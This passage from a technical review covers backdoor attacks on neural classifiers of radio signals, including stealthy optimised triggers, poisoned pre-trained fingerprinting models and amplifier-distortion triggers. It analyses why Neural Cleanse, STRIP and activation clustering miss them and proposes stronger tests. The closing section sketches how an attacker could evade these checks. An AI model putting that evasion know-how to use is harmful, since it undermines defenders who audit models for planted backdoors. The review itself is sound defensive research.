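where p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. Entropy is 0 when the network is certain and 3.46 bits when it spreads its probability evenly over eleven classes. STRIP averages the entropy over the mixtures and flags the input if the average is unusually low. The defender sets the threshold from clean inputs, for example so that only 1% of them fall below it.

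STRIP needs only the network's output probabilities, so it also works on a model whose parameters are hidden. However, using 100 mixtures means classifying 100 signals instead of one. A radio receiver that classifies a continuous stream might be able to check only a sample of it.

Mixing radio signals can also produce misleadingly consistent answers. If one QPSK signal has twice the amplitude of another, and their phases and timing are aligned, their sum has the sixteen points of QAM16. A network without a backdoor could confidently classify such a mixture as QAM16. Averaging the entropy of separate predictions has another weakness, because a network that confidently gives a different answer for each mixture also gets a low score.

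### Optimised triggers

In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack on RF Signal Classification*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested both methods against an attacker who controls outsourced training. This attacker optimises the trigger and the network together, and penalises triggers that change the signal too much. The experiments used one network to classify 24 modulations at an SNR of 30 dB and another to distinguish 16 transmitters of the same model. The attacker altered a tenth of the I/Q samples in a tenth of the training recordings.

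The attack succeeded more than 99.2% of the time on average. With a backdoor, clean accuracy was 92.1% to 92.5% for modulation and 97.7% to 98.6% for transmitters, compared with 92.5% and 98.2% without one. The largest drop was less than 0.6 percentage points.

In *RF Domain Backdoor Attack on Signal Classification Via Stealthy Trigger*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) added a version of the attack in which the poisoned recordings keep their correct labels. The table shows that this version needed a stronger trigger. The last column gives the squared change to the signal as a share of the signal's variance, which is close to a power ratio.

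| Labels of poisoned recordings | Task | Attack success rate | Relative trigger power |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Modulation | 100% | 1.1–1.2% |
| False | Transmitter | 99.3–99.6% | 0.11–0.24% |
| Correct | Modulation | Over 99.5% | 8.4–9.1% |
| Correct | Transmitter | Over 99.8% | 6.2–6.9% |

Both versions passed Neural Cleanse and STRIP. With false labels, every Neural Cleanse anomaly index was below 2. The STRIP entropies of the backdoored modulation classifier largely overlapped with those of a clean one, mostly between 0 and 0.4. The 2024 paper repeats the 2023 results for false labels, so only its results for correct labels are new evidence.

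The low entropies suggest that STRIP had little chance of working. With 24 classes, entropy can reach about 4.6 bits. Unless the researchers rescaled the values, the clean network was already confident about most mixtures, so a trigger could not have made it much more confident.

Neural Cleanse may have failed because small perturbations can mislead undefended radio networks even without a backdoor. If a weak pattern can push most signals into any class, the backdoor's target class will not stand out. This explanation would fit Weng and colleagues' finding that Neural Cleanse worked better on an adversarially trained image network, though the poisoned labels also differed in that experiment.

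The attack assumes that malware on the receiver adds the trigger to incoming signals, although an attacker with that much control could probably change the classifier's answer directly. The results therefore show that the checks can miss an optimised trigger, but not that such a trigger would still work after crossing a radio channel.

### Backdoors in pre-trained fingerprinting models

*Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* describes how an attacker retrains a pre-trained fingerprinting model so that each of eight faint noise triggers produces its own distinctive list of output values. The user trains the device classifier later, so the backdoor has no target class when the attacker plants it. The classifier assigns each list to some device, but the attacker cannot choose which one.

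The experiments used nine pre-trained models on each of five Wi-Fi and LoRa datasets. The models misidentified the device in triggered recordings between 73% and 99% of the time. These rates count any wrong device as a successful attack, so they include ordinary mistakes, and random guessing among ten devices would be wrong 90% of the time. Accuracy on clean recordings usually fell by less than one percentage point or rose, but two models lost more than 5 points on the ORACLE Wi-Fi dataset.

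STRIP found almost no difference between backdoored and clean models. The average entropy differed by less than 0.01 in 40 of the 45 cases. STRIP is designed to detect a decrease in entropy, but the largest decrease was about 0.02, smaller than the largest increase of about 0.05. An isolation forest, which flags recordings that a few random splits separate from the rest of the data, did little better. Adding the trigger raised the share of apparent outliers by at most 6.4 percentage points and lowered it on two datasets.

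Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each class, so the defender could run it only after training a classifier on top of the model. In two cases with ten devices, the eight triggers led to seven different devices. The median trigger size would then probably belong to a backdoored class, and none of the backdoored classes would stand out as having an unusually small trigger.

The journal version, *Unveiling the Threat* by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), also tested whether a defender could remove the backdoor without finding it. Fine-tuning the pre-trained model on clean recordings had little effect in most cases, even when it updated up to 60% of the parameters. The researchers suggest that clean signals don't activate the neurons responsible for the backdoor, so fine-tuning hardly changes them.

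A second defence fine-tuned a copy of the model and used it as a teacher for the original. On the CORES Wi-Fi dataset, this reduced one model's error rate on triggered recordings from 94% to 11%. But the rate remained above 50% in 32 of the 45 cases, and clean accuracy fell in about a third of them, from 91% to 51% in the worst case. Some of the remaining errors on triggered recordings must therefore be ordinary mistakes by a damaged network rather than the result of a working backdoor.

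### Amplifier distortion

Salmi and Bogucka's amplifier-distortion attack uses OFDM signals, which divide data among many narrow carriers. The amplifier cuts off the highest signal peaks, and the attacker adds distortion by pushing selected samples past the amplifier's limit. In simulation, poisoning 5% of the transmitted symbols gave an attack success rate of around 95% at an SNR of 8 dB, and the rate stayed above 92% from −8 to 10 dB.

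None of the three checks found the backdoor. The Neural Cleanse indices for the eleven modulations were between 0.92 and 1.13, well below the threshold of 2. The average STRIP entropies were 1.83 for clean signals and 1.81 for triggered ones, and what the paper calls detection confidence was below 54%. The activation clustering score was about 0.07, below the threshold of 0.4.

Under the standard formula, a single model could not produce eleven Neural Cleanse scores between 0.92 and 1.13, because the middle class must score 0 and the median score must be about 0.67. Salmi and Bogucka may have calculated the index differently or averaged it over several models. Without knowing which method they used, it is hard to compare their scores with the threshold of 2.

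They explain that Neural Cleanse failed because an added pattern cannot approximate the amplifier's distortion. That is true of the physical distortion, which depends on the signal's own peaks, but their simulated attacker activates the backdoor by adding an estimated distortion waveform to someone else's signal. The attacker picks each waveform at random from a stored set, and the attack succeeds more than 90% of the time. At least some of the waveforms must therefore work on most signals, so a suitable added pattern exists. Neural Cleanse, which looks for patterns with small masks, may have missed it because the waveform spreads over the whole recording.

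The clustering test does not show that activation clustering would miss the poison in the training data. Chen and colleagues designed the method for training samples, but Salmi and Bogucka applied it to clean and triggered test signals. If they clustered all the modulations together, the two clusters may have reflected differences between modulations rather than the trigger. Even if they clustered each class separately, the test signals lacked the false labels that put poisoned training samples in the target class.

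The 0.4 threshold is also so strict that it would have missed every poisoned class in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The radio score is lower than the scores of all those classes, but the test would have been more informative if it had used the poisoned training set.

### Triggers placed by feature attribution

*On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) simulates an attacker who uses approximate Shapley values to find the part of a signal that most affects the classifier's output. The attacker places the trigger there and gives it features of the target class. The attacker has the training data but does not know the network's design or parameters.

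The table compares this attack with two earlier ones. The success rates are for a convolutional network at an SNR of 8 dB. The entropy gap is the difference in average STRIP entropy between clean and triggered signals.

| Trigger | Attack success rate | Neural Cleanse index | STRIP entropy gap | STRIP confidence | Clustering detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placed by feature attribution | 79.4% | 0.92–1.13 | 0.02 | 54% | 8.15% |
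| Noise at random positions | 65.1% | 1.1 | 0.05 | 60% | 29.3% |
| Two independent patterns in I and Q | 78.2% | 2.6 | 0.8 | 95% | 72.2% |

All three checks worked much better against the attack with separate I and Q patterns, which shows that they can detect some radio backdoors. This attack was almost as successful at this SNR as the one guided by feature attribution, so a higher success rate does not explain why it was easier to detect. Its pattern may have been closer to the fixed pattern that Neural Cleanse and STRIP are designed to detect.

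The results for feature attribution and amplifier distortion are best treated as one set until the researchers clarify why they match. Both papers report a Neural Cleanse range of 0.92 to 1.13 and a STRIP confidence of 54%. The entropy gap of 0.02 in one also matches the difference between the entropies in the other, 1.83 and 1.81. The two attacks use different triggers, and the signals have different numbers of carriers, so the results are unlikely to match by chance. Neither paper explains the match, and it is unclear which attack the figures describe.

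### Where the assumptions fail

Neural Cleanse works best when one small, fixed pattern sends nearly every input to one class, a condition that a phase rotation does not meet. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) reports a similar failure on images, with a trigger that covered the whole image and varied from one image to the next. *CUBA* (2025), also on images, notes that Neural Cleanse is less effective against large or scattered triggers.

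A backdoor that works only some of the time can be harder to find too. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) compared image models with high and low attack success rates. Neural Cleanse identified the target class when the success rate was high, but could not distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one when it was low. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that works on almost all inputs, so it may need a much larger pattern than the attacker does. In radio, an attacker who only wants to disguise QAM16 as 8PSK does not need a trigger that also works on BPSK.

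STRIP fails if mixing stops the trigger from working. Suppose a trigger has 1.2% of its signal's power. If the defender mixes that signal equally with another of the same power, the second signal is more than 80 times as powerful as the trigger. If the network no longer responds to the trigger, it classifies the mixture as it would a mixture of two clean signals. Giving the suspect signal 90% of the amplitude would preserve the trigger better, but a clean signal would also keep its original classification more often, which would lower the entropy of its predictions.

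Amplifier distortion could be especially sensitive to mixing because it depends on where the signal's peaks occur. Adding another signal changes those peaks and may hide the relationship the network learned. Salmi and Bogucka instead attribute STRIP's failure to a trigger that changes the signal's amplitude but not its underlying structure. Neither explanation has direct support, because the experiment did not measure how often the backdoor still worked after mixing.

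STRIP also assumes that a trigger leads consistently to one class. *CUBA* used an untargeted backdoor, which causes wrong answers without directing them all to the same class, and the triggered images had high entropy. In the pre-trained fingerprinting attack, however, each trigger produces a fixed output, so the classifier should still give consistent answers if the trigger survives mixing. STRIP more likely failed on that attack because mixing weakened the trigger.

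### What a stronger test would need

A stronger version of Neural Cleanse would search for changes that radio signals can actually undergo. If T_a(x) is a signal altered by an amount a, the defender could minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ L(f(T_a(xᵢ)), t) + λ × size(a).

For a rotation, a is an angle. Trying every whole degree on 1,000 trusted recordings would take 360,000 classifications and no gradient computations. For amplifier distortion, a could be the level at which the amplifier cuts off peaks. For an added waveform, the search would limit power instead of the number of altered positions. The defender should compare sizes only within each type of change, since an angle and a power ratio have different scales.

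The search should also cover ordered pairs of classes. A search for a change that turns only QAM16 into 8PSK could find a backdoor that does not affect other modulations. Eleven modulations give 110 such pairs, so each type of change would require ten times as many searches as before. Similar pairs such as QAM16 and QAM64 would have small trigger sizes even in a clean model.

A defender could find the normal trigger size for each pair by training several clean reference networks of the same design on trusted or simulated signals and running the same searches on them. A trigger in the suspect model that is unusually small by this standard would be more informative than one that is small only compared with those for other modulations. This method would also work for a two-class model, where the standard anomaly index cannot detect anything. The reference signals would need phases, noise levels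 and channels similar to those in the suspect model's training data. Otherwise, an ordinary sensitivity to rotation could look like a backdoor.

STRIP needs similar adjustments. *GhostWord* (2026), a study of backdoors in speech recognition, tests a version adapted to triggers that affect individual words. A radio defender could alter one short section of a recording at a time, leaving a trigger elsewhere intact. This would work better for a trigger that is a short burst than for one that distorts the whole recording. The defender could also try several mixing strengths and set a separate threshold for each SNR, because noise changes the entropy of clean signals.

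Every experiment should include a simple backdoor that the check is known to detect. If the check misses that one too, the problem may be its settings rather than the new trigger. Salmi and Bogucka's comparison of three attacks partly does this. Researchers should also report how many backdoored models or triggered signals the check catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 1% of clean models or signals. A detection confidence of 54% is much harder to interpret because it does not measure how many clean signals the receiver would wrongly reject.

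An attacker who knows about these checks is harder to detect. If they control training, they could add a penalty whenever the target class becomes easier to reach than the others, or train the network to be uncertain about mixtures that contain the trigger. The 2023 attack kept its trigger small but did not optimise directly against either check. Tests with real transmitters would also have to measure whether a trigger designed to evade the checks still works after passing through an amplifier and a changing channel, since the attacker might have to make it stronger and therefore easier to find.
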